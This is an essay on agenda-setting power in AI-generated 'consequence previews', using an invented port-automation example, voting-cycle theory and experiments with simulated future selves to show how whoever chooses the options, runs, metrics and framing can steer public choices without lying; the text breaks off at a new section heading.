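# Who Chooses the Futures an AI Shows the Public: Agenda-Setting Power in Simulated Consequences

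## What a consequence preview is and where choices enter it

A consequence preview is a simulated account of what would follow from a course of action, shown to people before they choose. A council might show residents how traffic and house prices could develop after it builds a bypass. A student might talk with a computer-generated older self who took a job instead of studying for a degree. Planners have long produced such accounts by hand, in workshops and economic models, which was slow and expensive. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write hundreds of plausible futures at little cost, so a government or company could show a preview to every voter or customer.

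An option is a course of action that people could choose. A run is one simulated future for one option, under one set of assumptions, and all the runs for an option make up its ensemble. An ensemble may hold thousands of futures, too many for anyone to read before a vote, so somebody has to choose which ones to show. The selector is whoever decides what the preview contains, whether a developer, an agency, a commissioning body or a citizens' panel.

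The selector can influence people without lying. Even if the simulator is sound and every figure and picture in the preview is a true output of it, the selector still chooses which options to simulate, which runs people see, what to measure and how to describe it. Another equally truthful selector could choose differently and lead the same people to want something else.

### The port example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A region must choose between automating its port quickly (plan A) and slowly (plan B). An agency runs a simulator 1,000 times for each plan and records three figures at the end of every run: average income, the income of the poorest tenth of residents (both in arbitrary units) and the share of working-age adults who have a job. The runs for each plan fall into two kinds, and all runs of the same kind end with the same figures. Results from a real simulator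 would vary more, but this simplification keeps the arithmetic short.

| Plan | Kind of run | Number of runs | Average income | Income of poorest tenth | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fast) | Boom | 700 | 140 | 50 | 55% |
| A (fast) | Bust | 300 | 90 | 30 | 45% |
| B (slow) | Steady | 800 | 115 | 55 | 70% |
| B (slow) | Stagnant | 200 | 85 | 40 | 60% |

Across all 1,000 runs, average income is 0.7 × 140 + 0.3 × 90 = 125 under plan A and 109 under plan B. For the poorest tenth, it is 44 under A and 52 under B. Average employment is 52% under A and 68% under B, and even B's bad runs (60%) have higher employment than A's good ones (55%). Plan A makes the region richer, while plan B leaves its poorest residents better off and keeps more people in work. Two residents could accept every number in the table and still vote differently, because one cares more about wealth and the other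 about jobs.

The simulator's 700 booms mean the region has a 70% chance of a boom only if the simulator's assumptions hold. We grant that they do, a large concession, to show how much the selector can do even then.

### Why people want previews for choosing values

Most forecasting serves people who know what they want and need to know how to get it. Previews also appeal to people who are unsure what they want. A resident of the port region may not know how much average income she would give up for a higher employment rate until she has looked at the two kinds of future side by side. Her reaction to them helps her find out what she values.

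Some philosophers have proposed doing this on the scale of a civilisation. EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* describes an imagined period in which humanity, having reduced the risk of its own extinction or permanent ruin to an acceptable level, works out what is worth pursuing before it does anything irreversible on a grand scale. Toby Ord and William MacAskill are the best-known advocates. Estimates of how long this would take run from centuries to millions of years. The wiki also records the main objection, pressed by Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, that nobody can remove the great risks without first making large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement or the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection was meant to prepare for. If the objection is right, people will have to do much of their reflecting quickly, while they are already facing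 these choices. That makes aids to reflection more attractive, and it also makes their designers' decisions more consequential.

MacAskill has since widened the idea. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he calls the long reflection one proposal, among other possible ones, for "viatopia", his word for a halfway condition from which a society can reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that future is. He distrusts blueprints for ideal societies because past generations were confident in ones that now look abhorrent. His provisional list of what a society needs includes keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and organizing collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. A preview fits that list because it lets people examine several futures without committing to any of them. *Viatopia* does not discuss who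 would present the candidate futures to the public.

*Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) sorts the dangers of interference with the process into corruption from within and a "hijack" of values or beliefs by bad actors outside. Whoever selects what a preview shows doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. A well-meaning engineer who leaves the poorest tenth off a chart because it looks too crowded has hijacked nothing, but she has removed one of the strongest reasons for preferring plan B.

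Forethought, the research organisation that published MacAskill's essay, has also described tools that someone could build soon. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) is the overview of a series on how near-term AI could help people reason and coordinate. Several of the proposed tools concern a person's own judgement, including "reflection scaffolding", which would work as a Socratic coach, and a "deep briefing", which would set out the facts that bear on a decision. These ideas are early, and Forethought labels its *Design Sketches* (2026) on this group of tools a rough research note.

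The proposal closest to a consequence preview is "scenario planning on tap", in Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on tools for strategic awareness. A user types in a situation and a proposed intervention. The system fills in the details, identifies the main actors and simulates what happens next. Language models play the actors, as in a role-playing game, and a "game master" model judges what their decisions lead to. The system repeats this hundreds of times, searches the results for patterns, and reports key statistics and turning points, which the user can ask questions about.

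Forethought thinks a basic version is achievable now and could be useful even without strong validation, since scenario planning has always served to stretch people's thinking. It acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 before 2030, and that a systematic bias in the game master would distort everything downstream. It also expects governments, companies and other organisations to be the main users at first, with the public benefiting mainly through them. If so, most citizens will never use the simulator themselves and will see only what an organisation chose to pass on.

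### The seven steps

To make a preview, someone sets the question, lists the options, runs the simulator, picks runs, picks metrics, writes or draws the result, and collects people's responses. For example, *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were each weighing a decision. A control group only imagined the future, with some guidance. The other participants talked with simulated versions of themselves, thirty years older, who had lived with the results of a particular option.

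The first choice is the question, which already rules out some options. Asking "How fast should the port automate?" instead of "What should the port do for the region?" assumes that the port will automate. Poonsiriwong and colleagues let each participant pick the subject, but it had to be an important decision for the coming year that the participant was unsure about, framed as a choice between A and B. Someone who was wondering whether to decide anything at all that year had to express that as a choice between two options.

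The question only partly determines the list of options. In one version of the experiment, the system added an option C, which it generated from the goals and values the participant had stated. A selector can therefore add options as well as remove them, and either way it decides which options can be compared. The port agency simulated two plans, but it could have added a third in which the port stays as it is, or one in which dockworkers own a share of the new machinery.

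The selector chooses the assumptions, the number of runs and the year in which the preview ends, so running the simulator is not a purely technical step. Had the agency assumed weaker growth in world trade, plan A might have produced 500 booms instead of 700. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a span of thirty years and gave the model each participant's answers about career, family, money, way of life and philosophy. Different questions would have given the model different information about the same person.

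Then somebody picks the runs that people will see, using a selection rule. The rule may be explicit ("show the most common kind of run") or just an editor's sense of a good story. If the agency shows residents one future for each plan, it can choose among four pairings, all of them genuine output: boom with steady, boom with stagnant, bust with steady, and bust with stagnant. The experiment with older selves avoided this problem, but its participants met only one future self for each option, so a single life had to represent all the lives to which that option might lead.

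The metric is the quantity by which people compare futures, and its effect multiplies with that of the chosen runs. Suppose the agency shows one pair of runs and one of its three metrics. Four pairings times three metrics give twelve possible previews, none of which contains a false number. Plan A comes out ahead in four of them and plan B in eight:

| Runs shown (A with B) | Average income | Income of poorest tenth | Employment |
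|---|---|---|---|
| Boom with steady | A | B | B |
| Boom with stagnant | A | A | B |
| Bust with steady | B | B | B |
| Bust with stagnant | A | B | B |

A selector who wants plan A to win has four honest ways to make it look better, and one who wants plan B to win has eight. A selector who favors neither plan still has to use one of these twelve, or show more and give the reader more to work through. The selector also chooses the baseline, the future against which people compare the others. Residents may judge plan A against plan B, the port as it is today, or a future in which a rival port automates first.

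Metrics can be qualitative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues organised each future self's memories around satisfaction and achievement, emotional ties to loved ones, and purpose. A designer with other priorities might have organised them around health or what the choice did for strangers.

Someone then has to put the result into words or pictures. Framing enters here, as the choice of wording, order, imagery and viewpoint for the same content. "Seven futures in ten bring a boom" and "three futures in ten end in a bust" describe the same ensemble. The biography of each older self could have been presented as a page of text. Instead, the system made a talking portrait of the participant at around fifty, by aging and animating a photograph they uploaded and cloning their voice from a recording.

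The selector still has influence when responses are collected, because the selector decides what counts as an answer. A ballot with boxes for A and B cannot record that a resident disliked both, or wanted to see more runs first. The selector also decides when to ask. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked participants which way they were leaning before and after the conversation, so they could see whose leaning had changed. An agency that asks only afterwards cannot tell how much the preview affected the result.

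### Agenda-setting power

Agenda-setting power is the ability to influence a decision by controlling what people consider, without dictating their answer. The idea grew out of research on the news and research on local politics, which differ in a way that matters for previews.

The work on news begins with McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), a study of the 1968 American presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, and asked them to name the key issues regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, they analysed the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political news, and classed items as major or minor by length and position. The media's emphasis on the main issues correlated with the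 importance voters gave them at 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

McCombs and Shaw took this as a sign that the news affects salience, which is how much attention a consideration gets when a person judges. They quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen's observation that the press often fails to tell people what to think but does very well at telling them "what to think about". They wrote that correlations do not prove influence. They had also compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so the study cannot show that any one person changed her mind about what mattered. Editors might equally have been following their readers, but McCombs and Shaw pointed out that five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill.

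McCombs and Shaw also tested whether voters simply attended to news about the candidate they favoured. Among the 45 respondents who had a preference, judgements matched the news as a whole more closely than news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons. These Chapel Hill voters drew on nine outlets that partly corrected one another, while a resident of the port region may have only one official preview. A preview can also be much more selective than a newspaper. McCombs and Shaw noted that a newspaper printed only about 15% of the material available to it on a given day, while an agency that shows two runs out of 2,000 shows 0.1%.

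Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe a later shift in the field from the salience of issues towards the salience of their attributes, which brought it closer to the study of framing. In a preview, the options correspond roughly to the issues and the metrics to the attributes. A selector can make residents think about plan A and see it as a matter of income.

As Stone (2006) recounts, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz wrote "Two Faces of Power" (1962) to criticise the treatment of power in Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?*, a study of city politics published the year before. They argued that a researcher who looks only at the decisions a city takes, and at who got their way, will miss the people who keep a matter from ever coming to a decision. Bachrach and Baratz later named this practice "nondecision-making", which means limiting actual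 decisions to safe issues by influencing a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. Their argument is conceptual and does not rest on correlations. Evidence for it is hard to find because an issue that never came up leaves little trace.

McCombs and Shaw describe editors who influence how important a topic seems to readers who could, in principle, have heard of it elsewhere. Bachrach and Baratz describe people who keep a topic from being considered. A selector can do both. Choosing the runs, metrics and wording changes how important the things residents see seem to them, while setting the question and the options determines what they can see at all.

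Suppose the dockworkers' union proposes a plan C, under which the port automates fast and the workers own part of it. The agency replies that its simulator cannot model shared ownership, which may be true. Residents then get an accurate preview of A and B, think hard about it and vote, so plan C loses without anyone voting against it. Formal work on voting rules has shown precisely how far control over the list of options can steer a result. Bachrach and Baratz point out that someone who later studies the vote carefully may still find no sign that anyone used such control.

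## Deciding which options get a simulated future

Suppose the agency gives in to the union and simulates plan C as well. Residents can now see three futures for the port: fast automation (A), slow automation (B), and fast automation with the workers owning part of the machinery (C). If residents compare the plans two at a time and no plan would beat both of the others, the agency can still pick the winner by choosing the order of the comparisons.

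### Voting cycles

Suppose the residents fall into three equal groups. Merchants want growth and dislike giving away shares, so they rank A over B over C. Dockworkers want to keep their jobs or, if they can't, to own some of what replaces them, so they rank B over C over A. Young people looking for work want the port to change quickly and share its gains widely, so they rank C over A over B.

In a vote between A and B, the merchants and the young people choose A, which wins by two groups to one. Between B and C, the merchants and the dockworkers choose B. Between C and A, the dockworkers and the young people choose C. Each resident has a consistent ranking, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern political scientists call a voting cycle. Whichever plan the region adopts, two thirds of its people would have preferred the same alternative.

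Suppose the agency holds two votes, first between two of the plans and then between the winner and the plan it held back.

| First vote | Plan held back | Winner if residents vote for the plan they prefer each time | Winner if residents look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

If residents vote for the plan they prefer each time, the one the agency held back always wins. If they look ahead, the winner changes in every row. In the top row, for example, a merchant can see that A would lose to C in the second vote, so she votes for B, her second choice, and B then beats C. The agency can still get any plan it likes by choosing a different row.

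Leaving a plan off the list is even simpler. An agency that wants A can drop C, because A beats B. One that wants B can drop A, and one that wants C can drop B. With these preferences, the agency that could not model shared ownership would have made plan A win, whatever its reasons for leaving out C.

Voting cycles need people to disagree about more than one thing. If residents cared only about how fast the port automates, and each preferred whatever came closest to their own ideal speed, the middle resident's favourite would beat every other plan in any order of votes. The agency could then get its way only by keeping that favourite off the ballot. Suppose the middle resident wants the port to automate 40% of its cranes, and the port stays at its present 10% if the vote fails. She will accept any proposal between 10% and 70%, because it is closer to 40% than 10% is. An agency that would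 like 100% can propose 69%, show residents simulated futures for 69% and 10%, and win. If the port had started at 0%, the agency could have proposed 79%. The worse the fallback is for the middle resident, the more automation the agency can get. If the agency also showed a simulated future for 40%, the plan would fail, because most residents would see that they preferred 40% to both.

### How far an agenda can carry a vote

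Cycles become a much larger problem when policies differ in many respects at once, as real policies do. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that unless there is a policy that no rival can beat in a majority vote, all possible policies belong to one cycle, so a chain of majority votes leads from any of them to any other. In practice, according to Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, a single person who controls the agenda can almost always design one that produces whatever outcome he wants. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, later proved a version under the weak assumptions that voters' preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The chain can then reach virtually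 any policy, even one that everybody likes less than some available alternative.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Three voters choose among four policies, w, x, y and z. The person who sets the agenda likes w best, then x, then y, then z. The voters rank the policies as follows:

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
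|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | w | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | z | w |
| 3 | y | z | w | x |

The current policy is z. The setter proposes y, and voters 2 and 3 approve it. She then proposes x, which voters 1 and 2 prefer to y, and finally w, which voters 1 and 3 prefer to x. After three majority votes the group has moved from z to w, although all three voters prefer z to w.

Those voters never think about the next proposal. Ali and colleagues recount Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast's 1984 finding that voters who do look ahead can limit the setter's power if she must announce all her proposals in advance. She can then reach only policies that the starting policy does not "cover". One policy covers another if a majority prefers it to the other and every policy that beats it also beats the other. Here z covers w, so the setter cannot reach w and has to settle for x.

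Ali and colleagues asked what happens if she announces nothing and makes each proposal after seeing the last vote. She still gets w, even though she can no longer commit herself to anything. In the last round she will always propose her favourite among the policies that can beat the current one, so z would become y, y would become x and x would become w. The voters know this. If they accept y in the first round, the group ends up at w two votes later. If they refuse, z stays in place and the remaining two rounds take the group to x. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w. Voter 1 votes for y, the policy he likes least, because refusing it would lead to x, which he likes less than w. All three would be better off if they could agree to turn down every proposal, but they have no way to bind themselves to refuse later ones.

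The general result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability: for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there must be another that both she and a majority prefer. If this holds and there are enough rounds, she gets her favourite in every equilibrium. If it fails, voters can sometimes keep the outcome far from her favourite. In the standard model, where each policy is a point in space and voters prefer points near their own ideal, the condition almost always holds with three or more dimensions and usually fails with one or two. So a setter gains by bundling issues, even settled ones. An agency that can't get the speed of automation it wants would have more influence over the outcome if it added the port's tax bill and a new ferry terminal to the package.

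The setter's power also depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues assume a limited number of rounds, and most public consultations likewise have a closing date. In earlier models they cite, where a group can reopen a decision forever, the setter's power shrinks severely.

These models may overstate the agency's power because the setter needs to know how people rank the policies, which an agency can at best estimate. They may also understate it because they treat voters' rankings as fixed, while a preview exists partly to help people form theirs. The agency could influence what residents want as well as the order in which they vote on the policies.

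### Committees that voted under an agenda

Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to decide, at one meeting and by majority vote, how many aircraft to keep and of what kinds. They had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. Preliminary discussions had already cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they reported research that grew out of this episode and concluded that, in some circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling the agenda alone. They did not claim to know how wide the range of circumstances was or exactly why the method worked.

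Their experiments used committees that eliminated options in a sequence of votes, with tight restrictions on what members could say to one another. People who can talk freely might notice how the agenda is influencing them. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), which they wrote with a co-author, describes a follow-up experiment that encouraged discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in the result. Residents who look at a preview alone at home talk to one another less than members of either kind of committee, so they are probably no better protected from the agenda's influence.

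In both the theory and these experiments, somebody puts options to a group for a vote. A preview can also change what one person wants by making some of her options more vivid than others.

### Experiments with future selves

The experiment with simulated older selves by Poonsiriwong and colleagues directly compared several option lists. After participants named two options, A and B, the researchers randomly assigned them to five groups. A control group of 37 thought the decision over in their usual way until they were ready to move on. The others talked with their older selves for at least seven minutes, and mostly no more than ten. One group met only the self who had chosen A, another only the self who had chosen B, and a third met both. The last group met both and a self who had chosen C, an option the system had invented.

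| Selves that participants met | People | What the researchers counted | Rate | Rate in control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 38 | Moved to A | 18.4% | 8.1% | 0.068 |
| B only | 39 | Moved to B | 15.4% | 5.3% | 0.054 |
| A and B | 38 | Moved to A or B | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.015 |
| A, B and C | 40 | Chose C | 20.0% | 2.7% | 0.019 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the avatars made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values for a single avatar are above that threshold. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call these results "marginally significant" in the body of the paper, but write in the abstract that single avatars "significantly increased" shifts toward the option they represented.

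The evidence may be weaker than it looks in the table. A one-sided Fisher's exact test, the usual method for small counts, reproduces the p-values for the groups with two and three avatars when applied to the published percentages and group sizes. For the single-avatar groups, it gives p-values of about 0.17 and 0.15. The paper also gives the share of the control group that moved to B as 5.3% in one place and 2.7% in another. With the lower figure, the p-value for the B avatar is about 0.06.

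Comparing the groups casts more doubt on the idea that one avatar steers people towards its own option. About 21% of the people who met both selves moved to A, compared with 18.4% of those who met only the A self. For B, the figures were 13.2% with both selves and 15.4% with only the B self. If one-sided previews steered people strongly, people who met only the A self should have moved to A much more often than people who also met the B self. The groups are too small to rule out a real effect, but there is better evidence that talking to any older self makes people more likely to change their minds.

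Even that finding has another possible explanation, since the control group had no conversation and no minimum time to think. Ten minutes with a good listener might have made some of them reconsider too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that held many other answers constant, and in it all four avatar groups were more likely to switch than the control group, with p-values between 0.013 and 0.052. But the model is a weak check because some of those answers, such as how confident participants felt, came after the conversation, and the avatars could have changed them.

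The most interesting result for a selector involves the option that the system invented. The system worked out what kind of decision the participant faced and proposed another option of the same kind. In the researchers' example, someone who is torn between becoming a doctor or an engineer and has mentioned a love of teaching meets a self who became a professor of bioengineering. Eight of the 40 people in this group chose the invented option, C, which they had not written down half an hour before. Only one of the 37 people in the control group chose anything outside their original pair.

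Poonsiriwong and colleagues see this as AI widening human choice, and for some participants it probably was. But the control group had no third option to consider, so part of the gap shows only that people rarely choose what nobody has mentioned. No group read about option C in plain text, so the experiment cannot show how much of the 20% came from the suggestion and how much from meeting a contented, talking version of oneself who had followed it. Either way, whoever supplies the extra option has considerable power, since one in five people leaned towards it after a few minutes.

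Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed every avatar to be contented. They told the system to describe how each choice could turn out well, so that participants would see the best realistic version of each path. This treats A and B alike, but it favours risky options, because a career in which most people fail and a few flourish looks as good, in its best version, as one in which nearly everybody does fairly well. Choosing which of an option's possible futures to show is a separate decision from choosing which options to simulate, and it has its own problems. In this experiment, the designers made that decision once for everyone.

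Participants may not have noticed how much the conversations affected them. The groups did not differ significantly in how conflicted people felt about the decision, how much control they felt they had, or how connected they felt to their future selves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that avatars may influence what people decide more than how they feel about deciding. If so, an agency that asks residents afterwards whether they felt free to make up their own minds will learn little about whether its list of options influenced their decisions. The researchers measured leanings, though, and did not track what participants went on to do.

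A related experiment, *Possible You* by Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, varied the number of futures shown but not their direction. The researchers recruited 209 people aged 18 to 24 and showed most of them either one possible career or six, presented as first-person stories with a portrait of the participant or as impersonal descriptions. A control group browsed the careers website of the United States Bureau of Labor Statistics. Participants who saw six careers felt closer to their future selves afterwards than the control group did (a regression coefficient of 0.78, p = 0.025). Those who saw one career did not differ significantly from the control group (0.37, p = 0.28). Commitment to a career rose with one future (0.17) and fell with six (−0.27), but neither change was significant.

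Pataranutaporn and colleagues read this as a possible trade-off: several futures help people explore, while a single one helps them commit. They call it exploratory, and it is a weak basis for design. The gap between 0.78 and 0.37 is little more than the standard error of either number, so the experiment gives no good reason to think six futures differ from one, even for closeness to the future self. If the trade-off is real, whoever selects the futures could use it without favouring any option. A recruiter who wants applicants to commit would show one career, and a counsellor who wants a student to keep looking would show six.

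### Options that nobody simulates

Options that never appear are harder to study, because people can't react to a future they haven't been shown. The future-selves experiments offer a little evidence about them. Before the avatars appeared, 8 of the 192 participants in the study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues were leaning towards something other than the two options the form had asked them to write down. In four of the five groups, participants saw no future self for a third option.

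The invented option, C, only partly fixes this, because the template that generates it limits the system to options of the same kind. One participant was choosing between law school and starting a family. Those are different kinds of option, so whichever kind the system picks, it will miss alternatives of the other. Someone choosing between two graduate programmes would probably get a third programme, when she might have wanted to hear from a future self who left university.

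The options a system leaves out can also differ from person to person. The system in *Possible You* drew three of its six careers from what the participant said she wanted and inferred the other three from her answers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues warn that such a system can absorb stereotypes from its training data, and they urge developers to check whether it ties careers to gender, race or social background. If the system showed a young man as an engineer but never showed his sister as one, each would still get a sensible list, and only someone who compared many lists could see the omission.

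Commercial interests can also leave some options without a simulated future. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a career-counselling service that partners with employers and generates vivid future selves mainly for the jobs those employers offer. The user hears the case for those jobs from a simulation with her own face and voice, and may mistake her resulting choice for an independent one.

Leaving out an option is not always manipulation. Nobody can simulate everything, and a list of hundreds would overwhelm the residents it was meant to help. The flying club had to discard nearly all of its possible fleets before it could vote. Some options, like shared ownership in the port, may be beyond what a simulator can represent, and inventing a future for them could mislead people more than leaving them out would. Adding options can also influence people's choices, since one in five people took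 up an option that a machine had just invented for them.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend showing people several futures by default and telling them plainly when a system shows only one. This rule is a good start, but a preview with two futures can satisfy it and still omit the option that would have won, as in the port agency example (69% and 10%). A fuller disclosure would also list the options the selector dropped and explain why. It would still miss options the selector never thought of. Those are most likely to come from the people who will live with the result, if they can propose options before the simulations begin.

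## Choosing which simulated runs people see

Even with a good list of options, the agency can show residents only a few of its 1,000 runs for each plan. Suppose the region is again choosing between plans A and B, and the agency prints a leaflet showing average income in one run of each. If it pairs a boom under A with a stagnant run under B, residents see incomes of 140 and 85, and A looks 55 points richer. If it pairs a bust under A with a steady run under B, they see 90 and 115, and B looks 25 points richer. Both leaflets report their runs accurately, but across all the runs A is ahead by 16 points.

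### Rules for picking runs

An agency that wants to be fair can adopt a selection rule before it looks at the results. The rules in the table are all easy to state and defend, but residents miss something under each of them.

| Selection rule | Runs shown (A with B) | Average income (A against B) | What residents can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random run per plan | Any of the four pairings | Depends on the draw | Every other kind of run |
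| The most typical run | Boom with steady | 140 against 115 | The risk that a plan goes badly |
| The worst run | Bust with stagnant | 90 against 85 | How likely the worst is, and how well a plan can go |
| The most diverse set | All four kinds, one run of each | 140 and 90 against 115 and 85 | How common each kind is |

Under the random rule, chance decides which runs residents see, and the agency's preferences play no part. A random pair will be boom with steady 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8), bust with steady 24%, boom with stagnant 14% and bust with stagnant 6%. About one leaflet in four would therefore make plan B look richer. Larger samples make this less likely. The chance that residents see no bust under plan A is 70% with one run, 34% with three and under 3% with ten.

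A random draw is also easy to abuse, because the agency can draw again. An official who wants to pair boom with stagnant will get that result after about seven draws on average, and readers of the leaflet can't tell that he discarded the earlier ones. Catching him would require an audit of how he made the draw.

A resident who sees only the typical run doesn't learn that plan A goes bust in three futures out of ten. Showing the average instead is also a problem, because no run ends with plan A's average income of 125. An agency that wanted to illustrate the average with a picture or a story would have to invent a future that its simulator never produced.

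Showing the worst case suits people who could not bear a large loss, such as a family with no savings. But in the port example, the worst case depends on the metric. Plan A's bust has a higher average income than plan B's stagnation, yet it is worse for the poorest tenth (30 against 40) and for employment (45% against 60%). With a real simulator, whose runs would all differ, the worst case also depends on the number of runs. If the agency ran plan A 10,000 times and plan B 100 times, A's worst run would probably look worse simply because A had more chances to go wrong.

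A diverse set has the advantage of showing residents the whole range of outcomes. But a boom that happens in 70% of runs takes up the same space as a bust that happens in 30%, and a resident who gave them equal weight would estimate A's average income at 115 instead of 125. In an ensemble with more kinds of run, a collapse that happened once in 1,000 runs could fill as much of the leaflet as the ordinary outcome. Software can pick diverse sets, but somebody still has to specify which differences between futures count.

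The agency could also show runs in proportion, with seven booms and three busts for plan A, and eight steady runs and two stagnant ones for plan B. Residents would lose very little information, but they would have twenty runs to read. A shorter compromise is to show one run of each kind and print how many runs were like it, though this works only if people use the counts.

### What a sceptical reader would infer from silence

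In theory, residents could protect themselves from a selective agency by treating whatever it leaves out as bad news. This reasoning comes from disclosure theory in economics, which is usually traced to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The theory assumes that the agency can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose the agency wants plan A and knows the chance of a bust, while residents know only that it is equally likely to be 10%, 30% or 50%. If the agency says nothing, residents will at first guess the average, 30%. An agency that knew the chance was 10% would therefore publish it, so that residents don't overestimate the risk. Residents could then infer from silence that the chance is 30% or 50%, which average 40%, so an agency that knew it was 30% would publish too. Only an agency that knew the chance was 50% would still have a reason to keep quiet, and residents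 who follow this reasoning will conclude from its silence that the chance is 50%.

The same logic applies to runs. A resident who knows that the agency ran plan A 1,000 times and sees only a few booms, with no count of the rest, should assume that most of the others were busts. To infer this, she needs to know that the other runs exist, that the agency could easily have shown them, and that it has a reason to prefer plan A, but many readers of a leaflet would know none of this.

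Even in a laboratory, where people can learn the rules, they do not fully behave as the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple game in which senders held private information and receivers acted on what the senders disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld unless they got repeated feedback, which residents voting once on a port do not get.

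### Why people don't correct for selection

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people fail to correct for missing information even when they know why it is missing. A computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants had to estimate their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them at least three of the other five numbers, always including every number on the same side of 100 as their guess. Participants could not start until they had correctly answered questions about how the computer chose which numbers to show, and they earned more the closer their estimates came to the true average.

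In one task, participants who began with 150 and guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two missing numbers must be below 100, or the computer would have shown them, so each is 70 on average. The best estimate for all six is (520 + 140) / 6 = 110. A control group of 38 people saw a 70 in place of each missing number, and their average estimate was 110. The 74 people who had to work out the missing numbers themselves estimated 119 on average.

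Enke scored every estimate on a scale where 0 means the correct inference and 1 means averaging the visible numbers as if nothing were missing, which he calls a "what you see is all there is" heuristic. Over eight such tasks, hiding numbers raised people's scores by 0.4 to 0.6. When he pooled this group with two others that faced nearly the same tasks, 60% of the participants were best described as either fully correct or fully neglectful. Most of the rest were inconsistent from task to task, and on average they too leaned towards the numbers they could see.

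Most of these people could do the necessary arithmetic. When Enke asked directly for the average of ten numbers that were all above 100 or all below it, nearly 80% answered correctly. He attributes the neglect to people not thinking of the missing numbers. In support, he found that a one-line hint to pay attention to the draws the computer was not showing cut average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10, even though it told people nothing that wasn't already in the instructions.

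Other remedies helped less. Participants who first did six tasks and learned the true average after each round neglected the missing numbers as much as those who had no practice. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that repeated feedback makes receivers more sceptical. The difference may come from the games, since the computer in Enke's experiment had no motive to hide anything. In an earlier version of his experiment, participants could revise their estimates after seeing those of two others who had received the same selected numbers, but they mostly kept their own. A public meeting might not help much either if the residents have all read the same leaflet.

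Random selection did not solve the problem. In another version, participants saw four of eight numbers and estimated the average of all eight. After the first number, the computer picked at random which ones to show. Participants had no bias to correct and only needed to remember that the four unseen numbers should average 100, but many again averaged only the four they saw. A resident who sees a single random run of plan A may likewise treat it as what will happen under the plan, even if the leaflet gives the odds of a boom.

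People also neglected the missing numbers more when the visible ones were harder to process. Enke compared a group who saw numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114 with a group who saw 130 four times. In the tasks he compared, every missing number was 70 for both groups, so allowing for them was equally easy, but neglect was about 0.25 to 0.3 higher in the group with the varied numbers. Stories about life in a port city are much harder to process than four numbers, so readers may have even less attention left to ask how someone chose them. This is an extrapolation, because Enke's participants estimated averages and did not judge policies. However, they knew the selection rule exactly, which readers of a preview seldom do.

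Selection neglect also appears when people learn from real results instead of a computer's draws. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of it in an investment game where players could learn from others' outcomes. The bias was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. A likely reason is that shrewd investors take only the good projects, which makes the average project look better than it is. If the agency supports its boom run with examples of ports that have already automated, residents could make the same mistake, since the ports with the most to gain probably automated first.

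### How picturing a future makes it seem likelier

The runs people do see can also influence them too much. Psychologists have found that people who imagine an event tend to judge it more probable afterwards. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's term for judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Enke considers this related to selection neglect, but in studies of availability, people are usually swayed by irrelevant information, while his participants overlooked relevant information.

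One preview could cause both errors. A resident who has just explored a simulated boom finds booms easy to picture and has no bust to compare them with. Showing her a bust as well would fix the omission, but it might make the bust seem more likely too. Her probabilities for the two could then add up to more than 100%, although they are the only possible outcomes of plan A in the simulator. The most diverse set of runs may therefore improve her sense of what could happen while making her worse at judging how likely each outcome is. Printing the counts next to the runs would let her check, but Enke's results suggest that she would need a reminder to do it.

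### Persuading people who know the rule

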